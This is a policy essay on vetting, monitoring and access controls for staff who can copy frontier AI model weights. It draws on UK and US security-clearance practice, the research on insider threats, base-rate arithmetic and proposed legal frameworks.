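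The system can work faster in priority cases, which are limited to about 25 a year. Mandelson's was one, and UKSV sent its summary 36 days after officials agreed that he needed DV, even with Christmas in between. A developer could not count on one of those places, and even five weeks is slow for the industry. In November 2023, within three days of OpenAI dismissing Sam Altman as its head, Microsoft had promised jobs to any OpenAI staff who wanted to follow him. That was an extreme case, but a researcher with two ordinary offers may well choose between them within a fortnight.

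The number of applicants is unlikely to be the obstacle. The government considered more than 170,000 vetting cases in 2017–18, according to the National Audit Office, so 500 applicants a year from British developers would add about 0.3 percent. They would add proportionately more to the DV caseload, which is much smaller and involves long interviews with vetting officers. Even so, a developer's wait would depend mostly on UKSV's existing queue.

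The developer can avoid much of the damage by hiring the researcher at once. Until her clearance arrives, she works through tools that let her run experiments but not move the weights. If officials refuse clearance, the company has had months to see what she can do without it. As an employee, she may also be able to appeal, which she could not have done as an outside applicant.

The arrangement suits a storage engineer less well, because his whole job is looking after the files. His manager will soon want to make an exception, much as the Foreign Office did when it let Mandelson see SECRET papers before he was cleared. Until the vetting result arrives, the engineer can work alongside a cleared colleague who enters the commands. This is tedious for both of them, but it prevents him from copying anything alone.

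## How well vetting detects insiders

Having a cleared colleague enter the commands helps only if he is less likely to steal the weights than the engineer waiting for clearance. He probably is, but there is very little public evidence, in Britain or elsewhere, of how much less likely he is.

### What good evidence would look like

Judging a vetting system requires knowing how many would-be thieves it catches, how many it deters, and how many harmless people it turns away. None of these is easy to observe. People who fail vetting never get access, so nobody finds out whether they would have abused it, and no government is going to clear a random sample of them to measure how many would.

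Officials can count the cleared people who are later found to be spies or thieves. This count is too low, because the most capable insiders may never be discovered. Martin and Mercer warn in *How Personnel Security can Inform the New World of AI Insider Risk* (2025) that organisations tend to mistake a lack of known cases for a lack of risk.

The British government publishes hardly any information on how well vetting detects insiders. Ministers will not say how many Developed Vetting (DV) applicants they refuse. The National Audit Office, Parliament's spending watchdog, has investigated vetting twice. Its *Investigation into national security vetting* (2018) did not assess whether the checks were effective, and its 2023 investigation also left out deterrence and whether vetting keeps malicious people away from sensitive information.

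The National Audit Office mostly measured how quickly UK Security Vetting (UKSV) processed clearances. It recommended that the Cabinet Office measure whether UKSV processes them accurately as well as promptly, which suggests that the Cabinet Office had no satisfactory measure of accuracy at the time.

### Insiders who were honest when they joined

The main British research is the Insider Data Collection Study, which NPSA's forerunner, the Centre for the Protection of National Infrastructure (CPNI), published in 2013. The study analysed about 120 cases in which somebody had misused legitimate access to an organisation. In roughly 6 percent, the insider took the job intending to do harm. In about 76 percent, the insider joined without that intention and later decided alone to misuse the access. In about 15 percent, an outsider recruited or exploited an employee who had joined in good faith.

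NPSA's *Understanding insider threats* (2015), a one-page summary for employers, lists circumstances that make insider acts more likely. Some concern the employee, such as personal problems, declining performance or an uncertain job. Others come from the company, such as poor management and ineffective grievance procedures, and no check on an applicant would reveal those.

If CPNI's proportions held at an AI developer, a perfect test of people's intentions at hiring would catch about one insider in seventeen. Vetting may catch more, because officials also look for debts, secrets and habits of dishonesty that might lead someone to misuse their access later.

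The 6 percent figure may be low because few people try to join an organisation in order to harm it, or because many try and screening stops most of them. CPNI studied only people who had got in, so its figures cannot show which explanation is right. Planted insiders may also be better at avoiding discovery, since they have prepared for it. The study covered fraud and leaks as well as espionage, so someone who wanted to steal model weights for a foreign state might not fit the pattern.

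### Americans who spied

The US Defense Department's personnel security research centre keeps a database of Americans known to have committed espionage or related offences since 1947. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947* (Herbig, 2017) analysed all 209 people in the database, using mostly press reports, biographies and other published accounts.

Of the 209, 138 held a security clearance when they began spying, 62 did not, and the status of the other nine is unknown. The two-thirds share with a clearance is weak evidence against vetting, because people without one seldom have secrets to sell, and millions of Americans have held clearances without spying. A fair test would compare cleared staff with unvetted people who had the same access, but no government keeps such a group.

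Of the offenders who began spying in 1990 or later, 43 percent held no clearance. Herbig attributes this partly to the growing variety of activities that count as espionage. Across the whole period, 21 of the 62 uncleared offenders had an accomplice with access, such as a husband, and another ten relied on what they remembered from a former job. A former employee of an AI developer could not memorise a model's weights, but could remember a good deal about how the developer trained it.

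Fifty-six of the 209 spied for five years or more. That share fell from 37 percent among those who started before 1980 to 18 percent among those who started in 1990 or later, which Herbig calls heartening. The fall may be partly an illusion, because a spy who started in 2005 and was still undiscovered in 2015 is missing from the data.

Financial checks would have raised a concern in only some of these cases. Herbig found reports that 68 people, or 33 percent, had trouble with debt before they began spying, and that 44 showed unexplained affluence while they were spying. The true numbers may be higher, since published accounts often omit such details. But the study has no comparison group of honest employees, so it cannot show how well debt predicts espionage.

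Ana Montes is the kind of spy that vetting at hiring is supposed to stop. A fellow graduate student recruited her for Cuban intelligence, and in March 1985 the two travelled secretly to Cuba, where their training included practice polygraph tests. Montes then joined the Defense Intelligence Agency, became its leading official on Cuba and passed secrets to the Cubans until the FBI arrested her in September 2001.

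When the CIA hired Harold Nicholson in the early 1980s, a check could not have found any spying because he had not yet done any. He began selling secrets to Russia in June 1994, after a costly divorce. He failed a routine polygraph test in October 1995. Investigators then looked into his travel and finances, and he was under arrest by November 1996.

Checks at hiring have some value. The Washington Times (2008) reported on an earlier version of Herbig's research, which included 11 Americans who had spied since 2000. Nine held clearances, and three of those nine had got them by hiding parts of their past or using false identities or documents. More careful checks might have stopped those three, though Herbig warned that 11 cases were too few to establish a trend.

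Newer work differs from earlier work more in emphasis than in findings. In *The Resource Exfiltration Project*, Jaros, Rhyner and colleagues (2019) studied cases from 1985 to 2017 in which people removed Defense Department resources, and looked for points where someone could have intervened. Martin and Mercer, who mainly study the risk from harmful AI systems, write that security practitioners still cannot reliably predict who will turn against their employer, and that many standard practices rest on limited evidence. They agree with CPNI that most known insiders turn after joining.

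### Two thieves among 500 staff

When offenders are very rare, even a good test produces mostly false alarms. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) is the standard account of this problem in security screening. The US Energy Department, which runs the country's nuclear weapons laboratories, requested the study because the law required it to give polygraph tests to some of its staff. The committee of scientists found the evidence on such tests "scanty and scientifically weak".

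The scientists also calculated the results of a hypothetical test, more accurate than the evidence justified, given to 10,000 employees, ten of them spies. If examiners set the test to catch eight of the spies, about 1,600 innocent people would also fail. If they set it so that only about 40 innocent people failed, eight of the ten spies would pass.

The National Research Council says that screening job applicants is harder still, because the examiner has to infer people's future behaviour from their past behaviour. Vetting at hiring has the same difficulty, whatever method officials use.

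The arithmetic also applies to interviews and records checks. The numbers in this example are assumed, because nobody has measured the real ones. A developer has 500 staff with weight access, two of whom would steal the weights. An interview flags 60 percent of would-be thieves and 5 percent of everyone else. A records check flags 30 percent of would-be thieves and 0.2 percent of everyone else.

| Average result (assumed numbers) | Interview | Records check |
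|---|---|---|
| Thieves flagged, out of 2 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| Honest staff flagged, out of 498 | 24.9 | About 1 |
| Chance that a flagged person is a thief | About 5% | About 38% |
| Thieves missed | 0.8 | 1.4 |

The interview catches twice as many thieves as the records check, but it is 25 times as likely to flag an honest person. With 249 honest people for every thief, most of the people the interview flags are therefore honest. A flag from the records check is about eight times as likely to be correct, because the check rarely flags honest people. But about half the time, the records check would catch neither of the two thieves.

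If the developer refused weight access to everyone the interview flagged, it would turn away about 21 honest people for each thief it stopped. It would do better to treat an interview flag as a reason to investigate. Investigating 26 people would take a few weeks' work, and most of them should be able to explain whatever worried the interviewer. A hit in the records, such as a false identity, is much stronger evidence, but the developer should still hear the person's explanation, since more than half of the people flagged by the records check would be honest.

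If two of the 500 people a developer vets are insiders, clearing everyone without asking them anything would be correct for 99.6 percent of them. A claim that vetting is "99 percent accurate" would therefore not show that it detects insiders.

Two thieves in 500 is probably also a large overestimate. If the real rate were a tenth of that, only about one in 200 people the interview flagged would be a thief. Known espionage is much rarer still in the general population. The Cato Institute (2021), a libertarian think tank, puts the annual chance that a foreign-born person in the United States commits an espionage-related crime and is discovered at about 1 in 2.2 million. Firms were the victims in about 16 percent of the cases it counted. Most foreign-born people in the country have no access to anything worth stealing, so the rate among engineers who can copy a frontier model is presumably higher,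 but nobody knows by how much.

The Energy Department responded to the polygraph study by proposing to test fewer people. In September 2003 its deputy secretary recommended mandatory screening only for staff with regular access to the most sensitive information, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy* (2003). This would have cut the number of staff subject to screening from more than 20,000 to about 4,500. Testing fewer people produces fewer false alarms and leaves investigators more time for each alarm, which is another reason for a developer to keep the number of people with weight access small.

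### The Canadian intern at NATO

In 2026 a Canadian intern at NATO faced espionage charges in Belgium. On 5 October Canada's public safety minister, Gary Anandasangaree, confirmed to a committee of MPs that Global Affairs Canada, the foreign ministry, had given the intern a security clearance. Opposition MPs asked how the intern could have been cleared despite a 2023 fraud conviction. The minister acknowledged gaps in the process, according to CityNews Vancouver's *Security screening mostly 'unimpeachable' but 'there are gaps'* (2026).

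The intern has been charged but not convicted. If the intern is guilty, vetting failed to stop a spy. Even a guilty verdict would reveal little about vetting in general, because nobody outside government knows how many people the same ministry cleared without harm or refused. Critics would also need to know how many people with a fraud conviction hold clearances and have done no harm.

The case illustrates how vetting can fail even when the evidence is in a public record. Officials may have missed the conviction, or seen it and decided that it did not matter. The conviction may also have come after the clearance, in which case only a later check could have found it.

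Canadian departments grant clearances themselves and can draw on information from the police and the security service. David Morrison, an adviser to the prime minister, told the committee later in October that a government-wide registry would help departments find out where information about a person already exists (Bronskill, 2026, *National security screening system can be strengthened, senior adviser to Carney says*). A registry would help officials find records they had missed, but it wouldn't help if they had read a record and misjudged it.

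### People who never apply

Defenders of vetting can accept the arithmetic and reply that much of its value lies in deterrence, which counts of people refused don't capture. Someone who plans to steal the weights may not apply to a company that will examine his finances and question his referees, or may withdraw when he reaches the question about foreign payments on the form.

Vetting plausibly deters some would-be thieves from applying, which would fit the small share of planted insiders in the CPNI study, but this is very hard to test. Counting withdrawals does not work, because applicants withdraw for other reasons. UKSV recorded growing numbers of cancelled DV applications in 2022–23, which the National Audit Office attributed to applicants finding other jobs. Intrusive questions may also put off honest researchers who do not want to discuss their marriages with a stranger, and neither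 they nor the deterred thieves can be identified in the figures.

Most of the insiders CPNI studied had no plan to misuse their access when they applied, so vetting had no plan to deter at that stage. An employee who is tempted years later may think about whether anyone would notice the missing files, but is unlikely to worry much about an interview passed long ago. Deterrence therefore depends heavily on what the employer does after hiring.

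A developer could estimate how many good researchers the vetting questions drive away by introducing vetting for some posts before others, then comparing how many candidates withdraw and what reasons they give. It would see too few thefts to measure whether vetting reduces them.

Vetting is also useful as the start of aftercare, because later reviewers can compare an employee's circumstances with her answers at hiring. If a researcher declared no outside income in her first year and a consultancy is paying her in her third, the reviewer knows that something has changed and can ask why she did not report it. Without the first declaration, the reviewer might take the payments for an old arrangement that nobody had thought to mention.

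That defence holds only if somebody carries out the later reviews. By the time of the 2023 investigation, UKSV had missed its target for scheduled aftercare checks on DV holders since the start of 2018–19. In July 2022 it began extending most DV clearances due for renewal by 12 months to clear a backlog of new applications. Both UKSV and the departments it serves recognised that this carried security risks.

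By contrast, History News Network reports that *Espionage Against the United States by American Citizens 1947-2001* (Herbig and Wiskoff, 2002), an American study of 150 spies, favoured attention to staff who already held clearances over an intensive focus on new applicants.

### Monitoring people who already have access

According to CBS News, Stephen Fienberg, who chaired the National Research Council's committee, warned that overconfidence in the polygraph might lead agencies to neglect other safeguards, such as periodic security reviews. A developer could make the same mistake with vetting if it investigated an engineer for months and then didn't check on him again for seven years.

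Continuous monitoring can detect changes after hiring. An employer can automatically search police or credit records where the law allows, log what staff do with its files, and encourage them to report approaches from outsiders. The US government has largely replaced periodic reviews of cleared staff with automated record checks, known as continuous vetting. There seems to be no published study of whether these checks catch more insiders than the periodic reviews did.

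Logs are a developer's best source of evidence about insiders, because stealing weights involves moving large files. NPSA's *Reducing data exfiltration by malicious insiders*, produced with the National Cyber Security Centre, suggests technical measures for preventing theft, monitoring staff and auditing events afterwards. But somebody has to read the logs. Google's logs contained evidence of Linwei Ding's first uploads for about nineteen months before its investigators found it.

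Monitoring produces false alarms too. If software checked the same 500 staff every working day and wrongly flagged one honest person in a thousand each time, the developer would get about 125 false alarms a year and perhaps no thefts. But these alarms do much less damage than a false refusal, because a manager can resolve them by asking. An engineer flagged for moving a file at midnight, for example, can show that a training run had crashed.

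Reports from staff are less dependable than logs. MITRE's *Economic Espionage* describes how researchers at the American nonprofit sent employees three staged recruitment messages, based on real ones from foreign adversaries and each more explicit than the last. It gives the reporting rate as no more than 39 percent. A skilled recruiter would probably be subtler, so staff might report real approaches even less often.

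Employees may also tell the security team only part of the truth. Benjamin Bishop, a defence contractor in Hawaii with a high-level American clearance, had to declare his contacts with foreigners. He began an affair with a Chinese graduate student and gave her classified information. According to Herbig, he listed her on his disclosure forms, but under a masculine version of her name.

Watching staff more closely might catch another insider like Bishop, but it could also make honest employees less candid. If a company tracks its engineers' spending, an engineer in debt has a reason to borrow privately and tell nobody at work. If it reads their messages, a researcher may stop writing down her doubts about a model's safety, and her managers will then learn of the problem late. Close surveillance may also create some of the resentment that NPSA's advice on management and grievances is meant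 to prevent.

The law also limits monitoring. *Insider Threat*, a paper from the security consultancy NCC Group, warns that over-monitoring individuals without evidence may breach their human rights and lead to legal action. In 2017 the European Court of Human Rights ruled against Romania in a case about a private company that had read an engineer's messages. The Romanian courts had failed to check whether the company had told him in advance how far its monitoring would go.

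A developer can avoid much of this by monitoring the weights more closely than it monitors its staff. It can log every attempt to copy, alter or move the files, tell staff that it does so, and read an employee's private messages only if it has evidence about that person. These logs would not show a job offer from a foreign ministry or a threat to somebody's parents, which the company will learn about only if an employee tells it.

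## Ways to vet staff, with and without government

AI developers already vet and monitor their own staff, but they publish little about how. Anthropic told the *Financial Times* that it runs strict personnel vetting, access controls and insider-risk monitoring, according to Constantin. Outsiders cannot tell from this whether a storage engineer must answer questions about debt, or who decides when an interviewer has doubts about the engineer. In 2025 Anthropic also set up a national security advisory council, whose members include David Cohen, twice a deputy director of the CIA.

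In August 2025, OpenAI hired Aristedes Mahairas, who had spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, to run corporate security. It closes off parts of its offices with turnstiles and "tented spaces", and keeps public and private meeting rooms in separate areas with different access rules. Meta has put its Superintelligence Lab in a building that other staff cannot enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit. Such barriers keep out people who are merely curious, but offer little protection against staff who work behind them.

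In August 2026 Thibault Sottiaux, a senior executive at OpenAI, also reassigned a quarter of its production engineers to improve its security systems, according to one of the sources in the Reuters report on AsiaOne. Some staff had complained for years that managers cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic than about security. OpenAI's shared code repository is large and confusing, which may once have deterred thieves, but an AI agent can now search it for them. Will DePue, a researcher who resigned in April, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in protection against insiders, criminals and foreign states.

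### RAND's five security levels

On 4 December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported on security reviews that rated OpenAI and Anthropic on a five-level scale from RAND, an American research institute. Two people familiar with the matter put both companies at or just below level 3, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026). *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) places both below level 3.

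Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. The objection is reasonable, because an outsider cannot see who has permission to copy a file. But in August Anthropic had written that its own security was not good enough for models at least as capable as Claude Opus 4. It described sophisticated insiders, and states that use previously unknown software flaws, as "out of scope" for its current safeguards, and added that no frontier developer meets that bar. A company has little reason to exaggerate its own weakness, so this admission is better evidence than the assessments.

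RAND (2024) developed the scale after interviewing 32 experts, two of whom specialised in insider threats. Each level corresponds to the strongest attacker that a developer's defences could probably withstand. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extended the scale from model weights to training secrets. The last column of the table gives examples of staff measures from that version.

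| Level | Strongest attacker | Measures that affect staff |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Basic security practice |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | Good industry practice |
| 3 | Criminal gangs and insiders | A programme to detect insider threats |
| 4 and 5 | The most capable states, up to their highest-priority operations | Vetting to a government standard; limits on researchers' travel and communication |

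Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe what each level would take, without recommending a level for every company, and warn that developers may need government help to reach levels 4 and 5. They advise companies that might later want those levels to start planning their personnel security now, because it takes a long time to build. A developer at level 3 can run an insider-threat programme without the state, but would find it much harder to arrange vetting to a government standard alone.

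### Three designs

A developer could vet its staff on its own, take advice from a government agency but make the decisions itself, or have the government clear them. The table compares these three options as they might work in Britain.

| | Employer alone | Employer with government advice | Government clearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who investigates | The company and any investigators it hires | The company, while an agency searches its own records | UK Security Vetting (UKSV) |
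| Who decides | The company | The company | A government body, though the company can still withhold access |
| What data they use | Identity and job records, references, public sources, declarations, access logs | The same, plus advice based on secret files | Police and MI5 records, finances, questionnaires and, for Developed Vetting (DV), interviews |
| Who hears appeals | A panel that the company sets up | The same panel, which may not see the agency's reasons | For existing staff, an internal appeal and then the Security Vetting Appeals Panel |

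An employer can start vetting staff immediately, without government. It can confirm their identities, catch lies about past jobs and find companies they haven't declared, and it knows which engineers can reach the weights. But it will miss any link recorded only in a security service's files, and its managers may be lenient with a researcher they badly need.

Government advice would fill part of that gap. The company would finish its own checks and, with the applicant's knowledge, send the agency her name and a description of the post. The agency would search its files and send back a recommendation. Just Security suggests that the government could this way keep sensitive information to itself and tell the company only whether to grant access. This would ease the difficulty with California's background-check law, since the company would hold no counterintelligence report for the applicant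 to request.

But advice of this kind may become a veto. Suppose an agency advises against giving a researcher access to the weights, without explaining why. A chief executive who ignored the advice would look reckless if anything went wrong, so he will almost always follow it. The agency would then be making decisions without having to defend them, while the company remained formally responsible for decisions it didn't understand. The researcher could not correct a mistake, because nobody she could appeal to would know what it was.

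The agency could reduce this problem by naming the type of concern, such as finances or foreign contacts, and by letting a security-cleared member of the appeal panel read the file. It should also tell the company how much it could search, so that nobody mistakes an empty file for an endorsement.

The company should submit the names of everyone in a given post. If it could choose whose names to submit, it might submit only those of foreign staff or of people who had criticised its safety record.

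Under full clearance, officials would take responsibility for the decision and existing staff would have a proper route of appeal. The developer would have to accept delays and could not overturn a refusal. It would also need a legal or contractual reason for the government to vet its staff.

### Private employees whom Britain already vets

The British state vets large numbers of people who work for private companies. The basis for this vetting differs between aviation, civil nuclear power and defence.

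In aviation, whether staff must be vetted depends on where they can go. A baggage handler is checked because she can reach an aircraft, even though she holds no state secrets. Aviation security law forbids airports to issue a pass for unescorted access to a restricted area until the holder has passed a background check. The main rules come from a 2008 European regulation that Britain kept after leaving the European Union. The Aviation Security Act 1982 also lets ministers direct airports and airlines to take security measures. The check is compulsory for the employer and for any employee who wants a pass.

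The state requires vetting in the civil nuclear industry because the industry holds dangerous material and information. The Nuclear Industries Security Regulations 2003 require the operator of a nuclear site to have an approved security plan and to use staff whose suitability the regulator, now the Office for Nuclear Regulation, has approved. The regulations also cover companies that keep sensitive nuclear information away from nuclear sites. The state regulates this information because of what somebody could do with it, even when it belongs entirely to a private firm.

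Under the UK Government's *Industry Personnel Security Assurance (IPSA)* (2021), a company with defence contracts can sponsor its own employees for vetting, but officials decide who gets a clearance. A company qualifies if it has a contract with the Ministry of Defence, a foreign equivalent or an international defence body such as NATO, or if it is a subcontractor to one of the ministries.

Sponsorship brings duties that most AI developers would find unfamiliar. A British director who lives in the UK must take responsibility for personnel security and hold at least Security Check (SC) clearance. A second British employee, the personnel security controller, runs aftercare. The company must monitor vetted staff for suspicious behaviour and for signs that somebody could coerce them. It must also tell them in its policy what behaviour it will monitor and how it will use the information. Officials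 review the company every year and assess it more fully every three years.

Officials also check the company itself. They check its entire board when it applies for sponsorship rights, and it must report any plan by a foreign investor to buy 5 percent or more of its shares. The company cannot appeal if officials refuse it these rights, but the ministry that awarded the contract can still sponsor its staff individually.

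### A legal basis for vetting AI developers' staff

A developer that sells a model to the Ministry of Defence could use the defence route to vet employees who work on the classified contract. But the engineers who look after the model's weights may never work on that contract. Sponsors can put people forward only where there is a genuine need, so a contract to install a chatbot on a military network would not automatically justify clearing those engineers.

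The defence scheme also requires a sponsor to have at least 20 vetted people, or to expect to have that many within three years. A developer that sensibly cut the number of staff who can copy its weights to a dozen might be too small to qualify.

The UK guidance on clearance levels offers a better argument, because it lets officials clear people for the damage they could do as well as for the documents they see. A department could perhaps agree to sponsor a willing developer's staff on that ground without new legislation. But the guidance does not oblige developers to put their engineers forward. A developer that volunteered would have to wait months for some hires to start, a delay its rivals could avoid by declining.

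The government could also require vetting for posts with access to model weights as a condition of a developer's sale. Under the National Security and Investment Act 2021, ministers can attach conditions to the purchase of a company, and they have used such conditions to protect sensitive technology from unauthorised access. This approach would not work for a developer whose ownership never changes.

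The nuclear regulations would be the best model for a permanent duty, because they control private information according to the harm it could do. Parliament would define which weights the duty covered, appoint a regulator, and forbid developers to let anyone working alone copy those weights without the regulator's approval. It would be sensible to define the weights by what tests show a model can do, such as help someone make a biological weapon. A definition based on the cost of training would soon cover models that were no longer dangerous by the standards of the day.

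Such a law would still leave a large gap, because most frontier developers are American and keep copies of their weights outside Britain. Britain could require clearance for an engineer in London, but her colleague in San Francisco might have the same permissions and no clearance. A foreign intelligence service would approach the colleague instead, unless the company blocked copying from San Francisco or the United States adopted a similar rule.

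### The American offer of help

The United States has chosen something closer to government advice. In early June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which mostly concerns the use of AI by the armed forces and intelligence agencies. It gave the defence and energy secretaries, the Director of National Intelligence and the head of the National Security Agency 120 days to form partnerships with "willing" companies to protect the most advanced AI technology. The partnerships may include "assisting with personnel vetting", sharing threat intelligence, testing companies' defences and making data centres more secure.

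The wording leaves almost everything open. An agency could search its records for each engineer with weight access, or only advise a company on what to ask at interview. Participation is voluntary, and agencies do not have to offer vetting even to companies that take part. The deadline passed in early October.

The memorandum also gives employees no rights they could enforce in court. If a researcher lost her access because of an agency's advice, she would have to rely on ordinary employment law against the company. The company might not be well protected either, because the security exception in Title VII covers only requirements that the government imposes, and voluntary help is probably not one.

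Another part of the memorandum could indirectly give developers some vetted staff. It orders officials to begin setting up a reserve of AI specialists from outside government, whom agencies could call on for national security work. Some of these specialists would presumably need clearances. A developer whose engineers joined the reserve would then employ a few cleared people, but not necessarily in the posts where clearance would help to protect the weights.

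### Technology control plans and the US guidelines

American defence, aerospace and chip companies use technology control plans, which are written rules on who in a company may see export-controlled technology and under what conditions. The plans let them employ foreign engineers without breaking the rules on deemed exports. Just Security argues that every frontier developer whose foreign staff might see controlled information should have one.

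The Commerce Department looks for six elements in a plan: commitment from management, physical security, information security, personnel screening, training and self-evaluation. Most of this is ordinary administration, but it helps a developer work out whom to vet, because somebody has to list the sensitive files, name the people who may open them and check later that nobody else did. A developer that designs a vetting interview before doing this may find out afterwards that a forgotten contractor account could copy everything.

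Just Security suggests vetting staff in the few posts with the most dangerous access against criteria adapted from those US officials use for clearances. The US criteria are set out in Security Executive Agent Directive 4 (SEAD-4), which has applied since 2017 and contains 13 guidelines. They cover much the same ground as the UK criteria, including foreign influence, finances, personal conduct and criminal conduct, but in far more detail. The guideline on finances, for example, lists unpaid debts as a possible concern and gives circumstances that may ease it, such as a divorce or job loss that the person has handled responsibly.

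Those published lists would help a private employer considerably, because a reviewer could work through the American conditions one at a time and record which applied. The UK factors rely heavily on vetting officers' experience. SEAD-4 also has separate guidelines on handling protected information, misuse of computer systems and outside activities, which suit an AI developer well.

Other guidelines are poorly suited to companies. The first guideline concerns allegiance to the United States, and a company should leave it out for the same reasons as the UK criterion on subversion. The guideline on drugs conflicts with California law, which forbids most employers to penalise staff for off-duty cannabis use but exempts posts that need a federal background investigation or clearance. SEAD-4 also requires officials to resolve any doubt in favour of national security. A company that did so would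 reject many harmless people, without statutory authority and perhaps without an appeal.

A company that borrowed the guidelines could apply them to all its staff. An actual US clearance would be much more restrictive, because only American citizens can hold one, with narrow exceptions. Many of the country's leading AI researchers come from abroad, so requiring clearance for weight access would exclude some of them regardless of their conduct. Britain's SC is more flexible, since foreign nationals with enough years of residence can often get it.

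The SL5 Task Force, named after the highest level on RAND's security scale, has proposed a standard that combines vetting with monitoring and limits on access, all stricter for more sensitive posts. Just Security cites it in support of the same graduated approach. Combining these measures matters more than the vetting rules alone, because a state running its highest-priority operation could well recruit someone who had passed every check.

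### Later American measures

The US government took several further steps on AI in the autumn of 2026, but none of the published ones added a vetting requirement. The executive order of 29 September requires agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". According to Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026), an alert from the law firm, existing laws, regulations and contracts stay as they were. The order also calls for a proposed new legal definition, which could eventually affect which companies other rules cover.

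On the same day, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary agreement with the president. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) gives its title as the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the companies promised strong internal controls, an independent outside auditor and a board committee to read the auditors' reports. None of these commitments is specifically about vetting, but an auditor could reasonably treat control over weight access as an internal control and ask how many people can copy the weights, who approved each of them, and how often a manager had overruled the security team. The board committee would then see these figures in the auditor's report, and few directors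 can have seen such figures before.

The administration also has a framework for frontier models but had not published it by mid-October (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*). Outsiders therefore cannot rule out that the framework contains conditions on staff.

### Four posts at one developer

A developer that has no help from government yet can use the UK test to match its checks to each post. It would ask how much damage a person in the post could do, directly or indirectly, compared with someone who leaks SECRET or TOP SECRET information. The table applies the test to four invented posts.

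| Post | Worst damage the person could do | Checks | Limits on access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product engineer | Leak product plans or customer data | Identity, right to work, employment history, unspent convictions | Reaches models only through the product's interface |
| Researcher who queries unreleased models | Obtain dangerous information, or collect answers to train an imitation | As above, plus outside roles and substantive foreign contacts | Logs of questions and answers; caps on volume |
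| Infrastructure engineer who can move weights | Give away or corrupt the model | As above, plus finances, an outside interviewer and yearly review | A second person approves each copy or change; access expires |
| Executive who can authorise release | Give away the model and order others to help | As for the infrastructure engineer, by an assessor who does not report to him | Directors approve any release; no personal access to the files |

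The product engineer should need only the equivalent of the baseline standard. He could embarrass the company badly, but nothing he could reach would threaten lives or national security. However, if he can edit the software that controls permissions on the weight store, he has indirect access to the weights, because he can give himself permission to reach them. He then belongs in the same group as the infrastructure engineer. The company should decide this from its permission records, since it can't tell from his job title.

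The researcher is harder to match to a clearance level. She cannot copy the weights, but an unreleased model may have fewer safeguards than the public version, and she may be testing whether it can help someone make a chemical weapon. She could pass on its answers. She could also ask the model millions of questions and use the replies to train a cheaper imitation, a method called distillation. An imitation would usually be worse than the original, and the volume of questions would be obvious in the logs. The damage she could do therefore seems closer to SECRET than to TOP SECRET, though much depends on which tests she runs.

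Questions about contacts and outside roles suit the researcher better than a full review of her finances. If she works on weapons-related tests, the company should ask her more questions, and in the United States it may need an export licence before a foreign researcher can take part. If she can also change the training data or the weights, she could plant a hidden fault, so the company should vet her in the same way as the infrastructure engineer.

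The infrastructure engineer could give the whole model to a foreign state. Whether this is comparable to losing SECRET or TOP SECRET information depends on the model. If it could help attackers shut down hospitals or power stations, losing it seems to count as exceptionally grave damage, and the engineer would meet the test for DV. If it is about as capable as models that anyone can download, a thief would gain very little. RAND similarly notes that once a model's weights are public, guarding other copies is useless.

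The company should therefore grade the model as well as the post, and review the grade when better models appear elsewhere. An engineer who looks after a three-year-old model may need only the baseline checks. This would spare some staff an intrusive interview and let the company concentrate on those who look after its newest models.

Without government help, the company cannot check the infrastructure engineer for links to a foreign intelligence service. It can carry out every other check in the table, and should assume it has missed something. If an agency later offers to search its records, his post should be among the first the company submits.

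Executives pose a different problem, because releasing weights may be part of their job. Meta and Mistral have both released model weights as a business decision, and an executive who favours doing so is not a security risk. One who would release them secretly, or for someone outside the company who is paying them, is. Executives can also tell an engineer to copy a file without giving a reason.

Large shareholdings and outside investments are normal for a chief executive, so a check on his finances would produce a long list that a junior reviewer might not dare to question. An outside assessor should do the check and report to the directors. Defence contractors already accept something like this when officials check their boards. The company can also set up its systems so that he cannot copy anything. He may decide that a model should be released, but he doesn't need to handle the files,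 and the engineers who do should refuse to release them unless they can confirm that the directors have approved.

### Fewer people, and two to act

Cutting the number of people who can copy the weights may do more than any interview. In the earlier example of 500 staff and two would-be thieves, the interview left an average of 0.8 thieves with access. Limiting access to 20 staff, chosen without regard to honesty, would leave an average of 2 × 20/500, or 0.08, which is a tenth as many, and would not require asking staff about their private lives.

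The calculation assumes that thieves are no more likely than anyone else to be among the 20. Someone who joined to steal the weights would try hard to get one of those posts, so the remaining 20 still need vetting. But vetting them would be much easier, because the same interview would wrongly flag about one honest person instead of 25, and the company could investigate that one case properly.

Most staff can do their jobs without this access. RAND notes that few uses of a model require anyone to read the full weights freely, and recommends interfaces that resist copying. For example, a researcher can send an experiment to the machine that holds the weights and get back only the results. The size of the weights also makes them slow to steal if the company limits outgoing traffic from the store. At one megabyte a second, copying a two-terabyte model would take about 23 days, which should give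 the company time to notice.

This would frustrate some people. A researcher who studies how a model works internally may want to inspect the weights in ways the interface's designers didn't anticipate. The company could give her a smaller model to keep on her own machine and a supervised room for the few experiments that need the real one. Engineers who repair the storage would still occasionally need direct access, so the company needs a two-person rule for them.

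If two of the 500 staff were thieves and the company paired requesters with approvers at random, about one pair in 125,000 would be two thieves. A blackmailer would have to coerce two people instead of one, and an employee under threat could truthfully say that she can't take the weights alone.

In practice, though, a thief may choose his approver, by asking a friend who trusts him or waiting until a tired colleague is on duty. Approvers who see forty harmless requests a day also soon stop reading them. The system should therefore choose an approver who does not report to the requester, show her exactly what will be copied and where it will go, and keep the number of requests low. Switching off the two-person rule needs to require two people as well, or a thief will go to someone who can do it alone.

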